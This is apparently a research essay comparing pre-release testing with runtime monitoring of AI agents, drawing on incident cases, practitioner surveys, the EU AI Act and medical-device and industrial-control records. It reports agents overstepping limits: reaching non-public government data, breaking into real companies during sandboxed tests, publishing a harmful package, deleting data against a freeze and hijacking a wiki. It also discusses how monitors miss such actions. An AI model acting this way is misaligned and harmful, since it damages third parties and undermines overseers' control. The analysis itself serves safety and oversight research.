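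At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and its email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to notify people sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours.

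The case has two detection delays because two organisations could act. OpenAI could stop its agents from repeating the behaviour, and it knew after 54 days at most. Only Services Australia could repair the portal, and its staff knew after 84 days. For a month after OpenAI knew, Services Australia was unaware of a weakness that another agent or a criminal might also have found.

Early accounts of the incident were also incomplete, so anyone who classified it from the first week's reports would have underestimated its scale. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, first said that contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it non-public.

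### Test environments with an open door

The Anthropic and Google cases share a cause. Both involved tests by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that evaluates the security of AI systems, and in both the models had internet access they should not have had.

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the incidents dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 systems.

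In Google's case, Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It entered the systems of the real company and two others, using a guessed password or publicly available login details. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that web searches for the company's name led Gemini to some of those details.

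These flaws would have been easy to test for. Before each run, Irregular could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment and cancelled the run if the attempt succeeded. It could also have checked whether any real company had the same name as the fictional one.

A simple monitor could have provided a second protection. Most monitors have to distinguish harmful connections from harmless ones, but a sealed test environment should have no outside connections, so any connection could trigger an automatic stop and false alarms should be rare. If such a rule existed, it did not keep the models out of the companies' systems.

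Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real. Anthropic's Claude did not stop when it recognised the same thing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The comparison is rough because the tasks may have differed and the companies supplied the accounts. But it suggests that training a model to stop when it goes outside its task can limit the harm when a sandbox fails. Stopping did not prevent all harm, because Gemini had already entered the systems.

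Google did not consider the behaviour to be misalignment. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that the events show why it is important to train models to act responsibly. Training may explain the stop, but the accounts mention no monitor that alerted a person at the time. Irregular notified the affected AI companies in late July, at least about two months after Gemini's intrusions, though Google may have known earlier.

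OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents in tests by Irregular. In a post on outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) says two testing partners found cases in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries. One contractor's set-up contributed to all of these events, although a list of them could look like independent failures at four AI companies. Repairing that set-up would prevent several future incidents at once, whereas each company's monitors would have to catch them one by one.

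### When a failure happens and where it began

Whether an incident database can show how many failures originate before release depends on what its coders record. In the AI Incident Database, the timing category refers to the stage at which the risk occurs, not the stage at which the failure originated. In one entry, a contractor for the New South Wales government uploaded the data of 3,000 flood victims to ChatGPT. The timing is coded as "post-deployment" because ChatGPT was already in public use, the main cause as human, and the outcome as unintentional. None of these three labels identifies a flaw in development, and the incident did not involve an AI agent.

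If coders applied the same rule to these six cases, they would probably place three after deployment (Replit, Copilot and Meta) and three before it (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). But if they recorded where the flaws entered, they would find at least one earlier flaw in every case, such as a permission, a design choice or a badly sealed test environment. A count by timing therefore can't show how many failures better testing would have prevented.

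Recording the origin is harder because a failure often has more than one. In the Replit case, a reviewer who can record only one cause must choose between the model that ignored the freeze and the permission that let it delete live data. Someone who wants to improve models may choose the first, and someone who builds harnesses the second. A more useful record would list each flaw, when it was introduced and the earliest check that could have revealed it. Two people should classify each case separately so that readers can see how often they disagree.

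The same problem affects how databases describe harm. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit incident as leading to "Loss of Production Data". Lemkin recovered the data, so a count of permanent losses that relied on this title would be too high by one.

Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from these six cases, just as they can't from METR's 44 incidents. The finding that all six cases had an earlier flaw is weaker than it sounds, because an investigator who looks back far enough will usually find one.

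### What companies publish

A monitor that works well leaves little public evidence. If the refund agent tries to pay €4,000 and the harness stops it, there is no customer complaint or press inquiry. Google, for example, confirmed the Gemini incident only after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. The company said it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended.

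This selection can make monitors look less effective than they are. Suppose monitors stop 90 of 100 dangerous actions, companies publish one of those successes, and five of the ten failures become public because outsiders notice them. Readers will see six incidents, only one of which a monitor stopped, and might conclude that monitors stop 17% of dangerous actions rather than 90%.

Companies also leave out failures, which has the opposite effect. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees said that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully answer the allegation about executives. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and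 need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment.

There may be many unpublished cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents, but only a handful of cases have detailed public accounts.

Companies that search harder for incidents will also appear to have worse agents. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and, for part of the work, its own models. A small company that reviews nothing will report no incidents and may have a cleaner public record. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. That is better evidence than no statement, but its strength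 depends on how thorough the search was.

Detection delays have their own bias, because researchers can calculate a delay only after someone notices the event. Suppose ten breaches happened in June 2026, and three were noticed within a week, three after two months, and four in 2027. In October 2026, a researcher would know of six breaches with an average delay of about a month, but the true average would be several times longer. The delays in the table probably understate the typical delay for the same reason.

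Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome it. Such a rule could reveal more failures, but to measure how well monitors work, researchers would also need reports of the attempts that monitors stopped and the false alarms they raised.

### Tests that look obvious afterwards

Once people know how a failure happened, they tend to overestimate how easily someone could have predicted it. This hindsight bias makes it look as if testing could have caught almost any failure. An investigator who knows about Meta's incident can think of the forum question that would have revealed the bad advice, but before the incident it was one of countless questions somebody might have asked.

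The work needed to catch a fault therefore looks smaller after a failure than before it. Suppose the refund shop's developers can think of 200 plausible tests before release, each of which takes half a day, and one of them would reveal the date fault. After the wrong payments, that test seems to have been worth the half day. But if the developers had no reason to prefer it to the other 199, they might have needed up to 100 working days of testing to find the fault.

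It is fairer to ask whether a competent team, knowing only what was known at the time, would have made the test a high priority. The answer differs among the six cases.

| Case | Test or review before the event | How strong the case for it was at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Try to delete production data with development credentials | Strong: the test is cheap and the possible loss severe |
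| Anthropic and Google | Try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox | Strong: isolation was a basic requirement of the test |
| EchoLeak | Check the design for ways to send private data out | Fairly strong: similar attacks had affected other products |
| Medicare | See how the agent reacts when a website refuses it access | Fairly strong: one OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access in late May |
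| Meta, unapproved post | Check that posting requires approval | Strong if approval was a stated rule |
| Meta, harmful advice | Ask the exact question that led to the exposure | Weak: nobody could have singled it out |

These ratings are judgements made after the event, so they are open to the same bias. They are more reliable for tests of a general property, such as whether a sandbox has internet access, than for tests that reproduce one particular chain of events, because a general test requires no knowledge of the later incident.

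Hindsight also makes monitors look more effective than they are. An alert for any agent that keeps trying after a website has refused it might have caught the Medicare breach, but it might also have produced thousands of false alarms. Agents are refused all the time, for instance when a page has moved or a login has expired, and many will have a legitimate reason to try another route. A fair test of the alert would therefore have to include ordinary runs.

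Investigators could reduce hindsight bias by having people who don't know the outcome judge the tests. They could give reviewers the original design documents for 20 agents, five of which later failed, without revealing which. The reviewers would list the tests and monitors they would require for each agent, within a fixed budget. If their lists included the decisive check for four of the five failures, that would greatly strengthen the claim that ordinary testing would have caught such failures. The lists for the other 15 agents would show how much extra work and how many unnecessary controls the same standard would require.

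## Surveys and rules: how organisations divide effort between testing and monitoring

Surveys of people who build agents give at most weak evidence that organisations that test little before release monitor more, as they would if they treated monitoring as a replacement for testing. In interviews, though, some teams described relying on human reviewers while they lacked good tests. The EU's AI Act requires both testing and monitoring for high-risk systems.

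### People as the main check

*Measuring Agents in Production* is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, carried out between April and November 2025. The main survey analysis covers 86 systems in production or pilot use.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark, meaning a prepared set of tasks with expected outputs that can be used to measure a failure rate before release. They relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system in use. Experts may still have tried out these teams' agents before release.

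In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people check their agent's outputs, 52% said they use a model as a judge, and 42% said they use fixed rules. Many teams combine these methods. Only 31 people answered this question. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%.

The 74% also combines testing, in which experts check outputs during development, with monitoring, in which employees approve an agent's actions in production. The figure therefore can't show how teams divide their effort between the two.

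In seven of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, gaps in evaluation led the team to rely on expert review while it built its own test set. This is the clearest evidence in the study that teams use people to make up for missing tests, although some of that review may have happened before release.

These teams also limit what their agents can do. Some agents can only read data, and others work in a sandbox where rules check their output before it reaches a live system. In the survey, 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. About half the systems mainly serve the organisation's own employees, who can often catch a mistake before it affects a customer. These teams' experience is therefore weak evidence for releasing a poorly tested agent that acts alone for hours.

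Human approval also takes more staff time as use grows. If an employee takes two minutes to check each refund, 200 requests a day require almost seven hours of work. At 2,000 requests a day, the shop needs more than eight full-time reviewers. Some interviewed teams reduce this work by having a model score its confidence in each response. Experts then review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others.

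Reviewers still need some way to recognise a mistake. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, and the team may learn that the agent was wrong only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. More frequent monitoring would not reveal the mistake sooner unless the team found an earlier sign of failure.

The researchers recruited many participants through their professional networks and focused on successful deployments. The sample therefore probably excludes teams that skipped benchmarks, relied on human review and then withdrew their agents after a serious failure, so it may make this approach look safer than it is.

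### When passing tests replace human review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. They found four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits before giving the agent a task
- planning the work together with the agent
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result

The developers had difficulty reviewing code that agents had written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These tests check the agent's output rather than the agent itself, and they act as a runtime check for the person supervising the agent. When the code passes, that person has a reason to read less of it.

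This saves time safely only if the tests would catch the agent's mistakes. In the ten agent projects that Xiong and colleagues examined, developers' tests missed about two thirds of the faults deliberately inserted into code that depends on model output. If a coding agent writes both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding may appear in both. A developer who sees every test pass may then approve a mistake that a careful reading would have revealed.

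All 17 developers had experience with agents, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues don't claim that the findings apply to developers in general, and they expect people with less experience to find oversight harder.

### Do testing and monitoring go together?

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has a larger sample of 1,340 responses, collected in November and December 2025. LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for observing and evaluating agents, so it benefits if readers see these practices as standard.

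The survey distinguishes observability (recording what an agent does so that people can inspect it) from evaluation (judging how well it did). Offline evaluations use a test set, usually before release, while online evaluations judge the agent's work in real use.

| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
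| Offline evaluations | 52.4% | Not given |
| Online evaluations | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluations | 29.5% | 22.8% |

These figures allow a rough check of whether organisations choose between testing and monitoring. If 29.5% run no evaluations, then 70.5% run at least one kind. The offline and online shares add up to 89.7%, so 19.2% must run both. If the two practices were unrelated, we would expect almost the same share, 19.5% (52.4% × 37.3%). On these numbers, 37% of organisations with offline evaluations also run online ones, compared with 38% of those without offline evaluations.

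The calculation assumes that everyone who evaluates uses one or both of these methods. LangChain also says that nearly a quarter of the organisations that run evaluations combine the two, which would be about 17% of all respondents. In that case, about 32% of organisations with offline evaluations would also run online ones, compared with 43% of those without. That would be a modest sign that organisations substitute one method for the other, but the percentages would add up to slightly more than 100%.

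Observability is common even among organisations that don't run offline evaluations. Overall, 89% of organisations have some form of it, so at least 77% of those that don't run offline evaluations must have it too. Among respondents with agents in production, at least 17% record what their agents do but don't run any evaluations. These respondents may read the records only after a customer complains.

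An earlier survey, LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, found that companies with at least 2,000 employees tended to combine runtime guardrails with offline evaluations, while those with fewer than 100 focused more on tracing. Small companies may be using tracing as a cheaper alternative to testing, or they may have started with the tool that takes the least work to install, intending to add tests later.

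### Confidence without matching controls

Surveys of security managers suggest that many organisations have weak controls both before and after release. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security vendor. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they gave each agent just the access its task required. At least 61% were therefore confident without this control.

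Two runtime controls were about as common. In the same survey, 34.2% said they check an agent's authorisation when it tries to act, and 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. The overlap between the three controls matters a great deal, but SecureWorld does not report it.

| How the three controls overlap | Organisations with none | Organisations with all three |
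|---|---|---|
| The same organisations have all of them, as far as possible | 66% | 32% |
| The controls are unrelated | 30% | 4% |
| No organisation has more than one | 1% | 0% |

The first row would mean that organisations with one good practice tend to have the others too, while the last would suggest that they choose one control instead of the others. The published percentages are compatible with both.

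The survey also found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. For 29% the action caused measurable harm, and for 36% it was a near miss. These figures add to 65%, so they are probably shares of all organisations, although SecureWorld describes them as shares of the affected ones. Without knowing which controls the affected organisations had, readers can't tell whether restricting access or responding faster prevented more harm. The counts also depend on how hard each organisation looks for incidents.

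Enforcement appears to be less common than detection. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 38% of respondents said an agent needs human approval when it exceeds its scope, 24% said the action must be logged, and only 11% block the action automatically.

The same survey found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. An organisation is unlikely to test or monitor an agent it doesn't know it has, so poor record-keeping can weaken both.

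### What the percentages leave out

In a survey, a team that ran 30 test requests and one that ran 3,000 can both answer that they test their agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no widely accepted standard defines when an agent has been tested adequately. Teams decide for themselves, for example, which unusual cases to include and how many failures to accept. Similarly, a respondent who has a monitor may never have measured its recall.

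Even if surveys asked better questions, other differences between organisations could still affect the results. In the LangChain survey, both observability and online evaluation are more common among respondents with agents in production. More experience or a larger budget may lead a company to do more testing and more monitoring. A made-up example with 50 start-ups and 50 banks illustrates this.

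| | Start-ups | Banks | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that test | 10, of which 4 monitor (40%) | 40, of which 36 monitor (90%) | 50, of which 40 monitor (80%) |
| Firms that do not test | 40, of which 16 monitor (40%) | 10, of which 9 monitor (90%) | 50, of which 25 monitor (50%) |

Across all 100 firms, those that test are much more likely to monitor, but only because banks do more of both. Within each industry, firms that test are no more likely to monitor than those that don't.

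A negative association would be equally hard to interpret. If firms that test less monitor more, that would show how they spend their money, but not whether their monitors stop the failures that tests would have prevented.

An experiment could answer that question more directly. A company with 40 similar agents could choose 20 at random for extra testing and repairs, use the same monitor for all 40, and use independent records to count harmful failures. If both groups caused about the same harm, the monitor would have made up for most of the missing tests. If the extra testing halved the harm, it would have prevented many failures that the monitor did not stop. None of these surveys includes such a comparison.

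### Barriers that affect both practices

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied why organisations find monitoring difficult. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding others through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops by theme.

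NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, defines six categories of monitoring. The refund agent illustrates how different they are.

| Category | What it measures | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Refunds that disagree with the courier's delivery dates |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides consistent service | Failed connections to the payment provider |
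| Human factors | The quality and transparency of the system's interactions with people | Whether employees understand a case before they approve it |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Emails that contain hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and other requirements | Refunds paid after a legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether many customers give up on valid claims |

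A company could do well in one category and neglect another. If the shop records every failed connection, it can truthfully say that it monitors its agent and still miss every refund with a wrong date. Answers to general survey questions about monitoring do not show this difference.

Rao and colleagues also define monitoring broadly, as any measurement taken after a system goes into at least partial operation. This includes field studies and repeated tests as well as checks on live actions. If the shop reruns its test set every month, it is monitoring the agent under this definition, even if nobody watches the refunds.

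The barriers they found include the difficulty of detecting gradual declines in performance, combining logs from different parts of a system, and finding qualified staff. Workshop participants and published papers also described how hard it is to expand human monitoring during rapid releases and to maintain oversight under competitive pressure. Organisations also lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and good ways to share information about incidents.

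Several of these barriers apply to testing too. A company that rushes a release because of a competitor may cut its tests short and have too little time to train reviewers. A shortage of specialists can leave both testing and monitoring undone. These pressures could plausibly make the two decline together, but the NIST study documents experts' views and does not measure how common each problem is.

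*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a large aerospace company where both testing and monitoring were missing. Employees in the legal department had built an agent that began to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would receive the alert, nobody knew. The employees were experts in their field but had no training in maintaining reliable software.

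Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that software checks repeatedly after an agent is released. For a document-reading agent, these include whether its sources are available, whether its tools return the expected data, and whether it still has a responsible owner. Much of this is ordinary testing on a schedule. It can detect a broken connection before a user does, but not a wrong answer on a case the checks don't cover. The prototype gave the expected result in all six scenarios they wrote for it, which shows that the idea is workable but not how many real failures it would find.

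Teams that have both tests and monitoring records may keep them in separate tools. Huo and colleagues note that platforms such as LangSmith record an agent's steps, but these records are poorly integrated with standard testing software. Developers may inspect a run to understand a failure without turning what they learned into an automated test.

### The EU AI Act's two duties

The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. The category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it could cover an agent that screens loan applications. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside it.

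| | Article 9: risk management and testing | Article 72: post-market monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests during development as appropriate, and in any case before release | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| Main duty | Test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance | Collect and analyse data on performance and check continued compliance |
| What the article leaves open | The failure rate that is acceptable for a particular system | How quickly the provider must detect a failure |

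A provider that releases a high-risk system without the required tests breaks the law even if its monitoring is excellent, and good test results don't remove its duty to collect data after release. The two duties are also connected, because the provider must include its monitoring plan in the technical documentation it prepares before release and use monitoring data to reassess risks under Article 9.

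Article 9 also requires providers to first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. For example, if a loan-screening agent misreads applicants' dates of birth, the provider should fix the code that reads dates, not just ask staff to watch for odd ages. A provider may still judge a remaining risk acceptable partly because of its controls, but it would need evidence that those controls work.

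Post-market monitoring may find harmful actions too late to stop them. A provider might analyse its agent's loan decisions only every three months, by which time the agent may have wrongly refused applicants. Article 14, on human oversight, deals more directly with intervention because it requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system. Article 26 also requires organisations that use such a system to monitor its operation.

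These duties have not yet taken effect for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. Companies that answered the surveys in 2025 and 2026 therefore described what they did before the law required either practice. A survey after the deadlines could show whether both practices become more common, but separating their effects would be hard because providers have to start meeting both duties at about the same time.

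### Safety cases before training continues

The AI Act ties its testing duty to a product's release, but July's Hugging Face intrusion happened during an internal evaluation. In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have safety cases covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment.

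In this position, monitoring is one part of the evidence, alongside how developers train the model to behave and restrict its access. For example, a developer might argue that its model rarely tries to leave the sandbox, that the sandbox stops most attempts, and that a monitor alerts staff to the rest. The developer would have to test each claim separately and show that the protections don't fail for the same reason. An agent that takes control of the network, for instance, might also be able to switch off the monitor's sensors.

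A safety case would make the trade-off between testing and monitoring easier to examine than a survey answer does. If a developer wanted to continue training with a weak sandbox because it trusted its monitor, it would have to state the monitor's recall and response time and explain how it measured them. A reviewer could then ask whether those measurements included types of attempts that were new to the developer. But OpenAI's position is a company's proposal, and its value would depend on who reviews the evidence and whether that reviewer can stop the training run.

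## Records from medicine, transport and industrial control

None of the surveys can be used to link how thoroughly a team tested its agent to how often the agent later failed, but records from older industries can. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, a summary of the evidence for each one, and a database of recalls. Researchers can therefore count the products that did not fail as well as those that did, which nobody can do for AI agents. Manufacturers must also report problems after release whether or not they tested a device on patients, so researchers can compare devices with and without patient testing under the same reporting duty.

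### Medical devices with and without clinical validation

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the manufacturer only has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and doesn't have to test prospectively whether it works on patients.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), often more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 came within a year of clearance.

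The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the number of devices recalled divided by the number not recalled. For example, if manufacturers recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, this ratio would mean they recalled about 10% of the others.

This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, because a third factor, called a confounder, may affect both. Publicly traded companies, for instance, made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their recalled devices more often lacked validation. Lee and colleagues obtained the ratio of 2.8 after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but they did not adjust for whether a device includes hardware.

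That matters in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 903 devices from the same FDA list.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

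Devices without a clinical study were recalled at three times the rate of devices with one. But device type alone could explain this gap if about 57% of the devices without a study contained hardware, compared with 5% of those with one. An imbalance that large may be unlikely, though a smaller one would still explain part of the gap.

After adjusting for device type and many other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical device with no reported problems has a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The ratio between the two risks falls from 3 before adjustment to about 1.3, and both risk estimates are very uncertain.

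The adjustment may also have hidden part of the effect of poor validation, because the model controls for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor validation leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, then holding the problems constant removes that part of the effect. The model is also designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. The real effect could be larger than 1.3, but these data can't show by how much.

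Both studies depend on what manufacturers disclosed, so a device without a reported study may still have had one. A reported study may also be a poor one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, but only four of these came with details of the study design. Recall rates also differ, from 4.8% of devices in that dataset to the 6.3% that Lee and colleagues found a few months later. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers.

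The comparison is still relevant to AI agents because the devices without validation had more recalls even though problems had to be reported. Reporting was also slow, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall in the study by Ren and colleagues. A refund agent that receives 200 requests a day would handle about 92,000 in that time.

Manufacturers often have to announce a recall when they repair these devices, but an agent's developer can change a prompt overnight without telling anyone. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a similar study of agents would miss most repairs.

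### Drugs and faster approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), new safety problems led to 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a drug's label) and 59 safety communications. These actions affected 32% of the drugs, and the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

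Some of this delay is unavoidable. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its frequency. Up to 3,000 people could still have the side effect if a million take the drug. A larger trial of the same length would not detect harm that takes a year to appear.

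Downing and colleagues also compared approval routes.

| Type of approval | Rate of safety events relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Approval close to the regulator's deadline | 1.90 | 1.19 to 3.05 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.87 |

Accelerated approval allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market on indirect evidence, such as shrinking tumours, before trials have confirmed that patients benefit. The review itself isn't necessarily short. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as those reviewed more slowly, which suggests that quick review isn't itself the problem. Perhaps reviewers decide quickly when the evidence is clear and take until the deadline over difficult cases, in which case the deadline itself may do no harm.

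The type of disease could be another confounder. Safety events affected 60% of psychiatric drugs but 21.4% of those for cancer and blood diseases, according to Fricker, a reporter for ecancer. Researchers can adjust for such categories, but less easily for how ill the patients were or how closely their doctors watched them. Closer watching finds more problems, which can make a drug look more dangerous.

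The definition of a safety event also makes a large difference. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) later had some safety action. Most of these drugs had new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Under their narrower definition, at most 12 drugs (23%) would count. Neither percentage shows how accelerated approval affected safety, because the figures include no comparison group of drugs with standard approval.

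The deadline result gives a team reason to look harder at an agent release that only just meets its date, whatever the cause of the association. The drug record also supports continued monitoring after good tests, since even large trials miss rare and slow harms. But a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so evidence from millions of patients accumulates, and doctors already know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. By contrast, much of the evidence about an agent stops applying when its model changes, and the new model may fail in ways nobody has seen.

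### Where control-system failures began

Records from medicine link testing to later failures but contain little about where the flaws began. Records from industrial control are more useful for that. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examines failures of the systems that run machinery and industrial plants. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the booklet's 34 incidents as percentages, which correspond to these numbers.

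| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |

In 22 of the 34 incidents (65%), the primary cause was present before normal operation began. If we count each later change as new development, as Avižienis and colleagues do, the number rises to 29 (85%).

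The share of failures that came from specification limits how much a monitor can help a team, because monitors tend to miss requirements that the developers overlooked. A monitor that stopped none of those failures but 90% of the others would stop only about half overall. Finding overlooked requirements takes a review by people who know the work, such as an employee who has dealt with bank reversals.

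With only 34 incidents, even a random sample would leave the true share anywhere from about half to four fifths. HSE did not intend this sample to represent all failures. It says the case studies show that "obvious defects could have been prevented", so the booklet probably over-represents incidents with a preventable cause. The analysis also dates from 1995.

The method of tracing each failure to the phase where it began also applies to agents, though the AI Incident Database's timing category doesn't record that phase. The percentages probably don't carry over. A factory's control system may run for years with few changes, and engineers can list many of its hazards in advance, such as a machine that starts while someone is cleaning it. Agents change much more often, so changes after release could account for more than 20% of their failures.

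### Production failures that a unit test could reproduce

The harness around an agent is ordinary software, so failures in other complex software may be a closer guide. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 randomly sampled failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. Users had reported every failure as serious. Two people investigated each one separately and then agreed on its classification.

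A unit test could reproduce 153 of the 198 failures (77%). The systems run on thousands of machines, but 98% of the failures needed at most three. Most of the failures were also deterministic, meaning that the same events in the same order always produced them.

Reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding it beforehand. Most failures needed at least two events, and in 88% of those cases the order mattered. In one example, a user uploaded a file and added to it, and then a new machine joined the system. These steps, each harmless alone, left the data without a backup copy. Developers who didn't know about the fault would have had to try a huge number of combinations to find it. The 77% is therefore closer to an upper limit on what unit tests would have caught than to an estimate of it.

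The 48 catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users, provide better evidence on prevention. In 92% of them, the software correctly signalled an error that need not have been serious, but then handled it wrongly. In one system, the code for handling a rare restart contained little more than a log message and the comment "TODO". When the restart happened, jobs hung across a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user had to log in to each machine to stop them.

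Yuan and colleagues judged that simple checks could have caught the faults behind 28 of the 48 failures (58%). In 17 cases, the mistake was obvious, such as an error handler that did nothing. In the other 11, any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed it. Developers could have done either kind of check without knowing the sequence of events in production.

The researchers also built a tool, Aspirator, that searches code for three such mistakes. They ran it on nine systems, whose developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found. Hindsight affects this result less, because the tool did not start from a list of known failures in those systems.

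In these catastrophic failures, detection worked, but the response made things worse or did nothing. A refund monitor could fail the same way if it flagged a wrong payment but the code handling the alert only logged it and then paid anyway. Agent developers have reason to worry about this, because error recovery was among the less thoroughly tested code in the agents that Xiong and colleagues examined.

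The data for diagnosis were often available too, since the software printed an explicit error message in 76% of all the failures. But even when the researchers reproduced a failure with as little activity as possible, the median log contained 824 messages. A person would have had trouble finding the important ones in the larger log of a busy system.

The comparison has limits. The sample leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, because nobody reports those as failures. The 92% therefore doesn't mean that error handling usually goes wrong. The systems were also mature and had passed extensive tests, while a new agent may have more of the simple faults that such tests remove.

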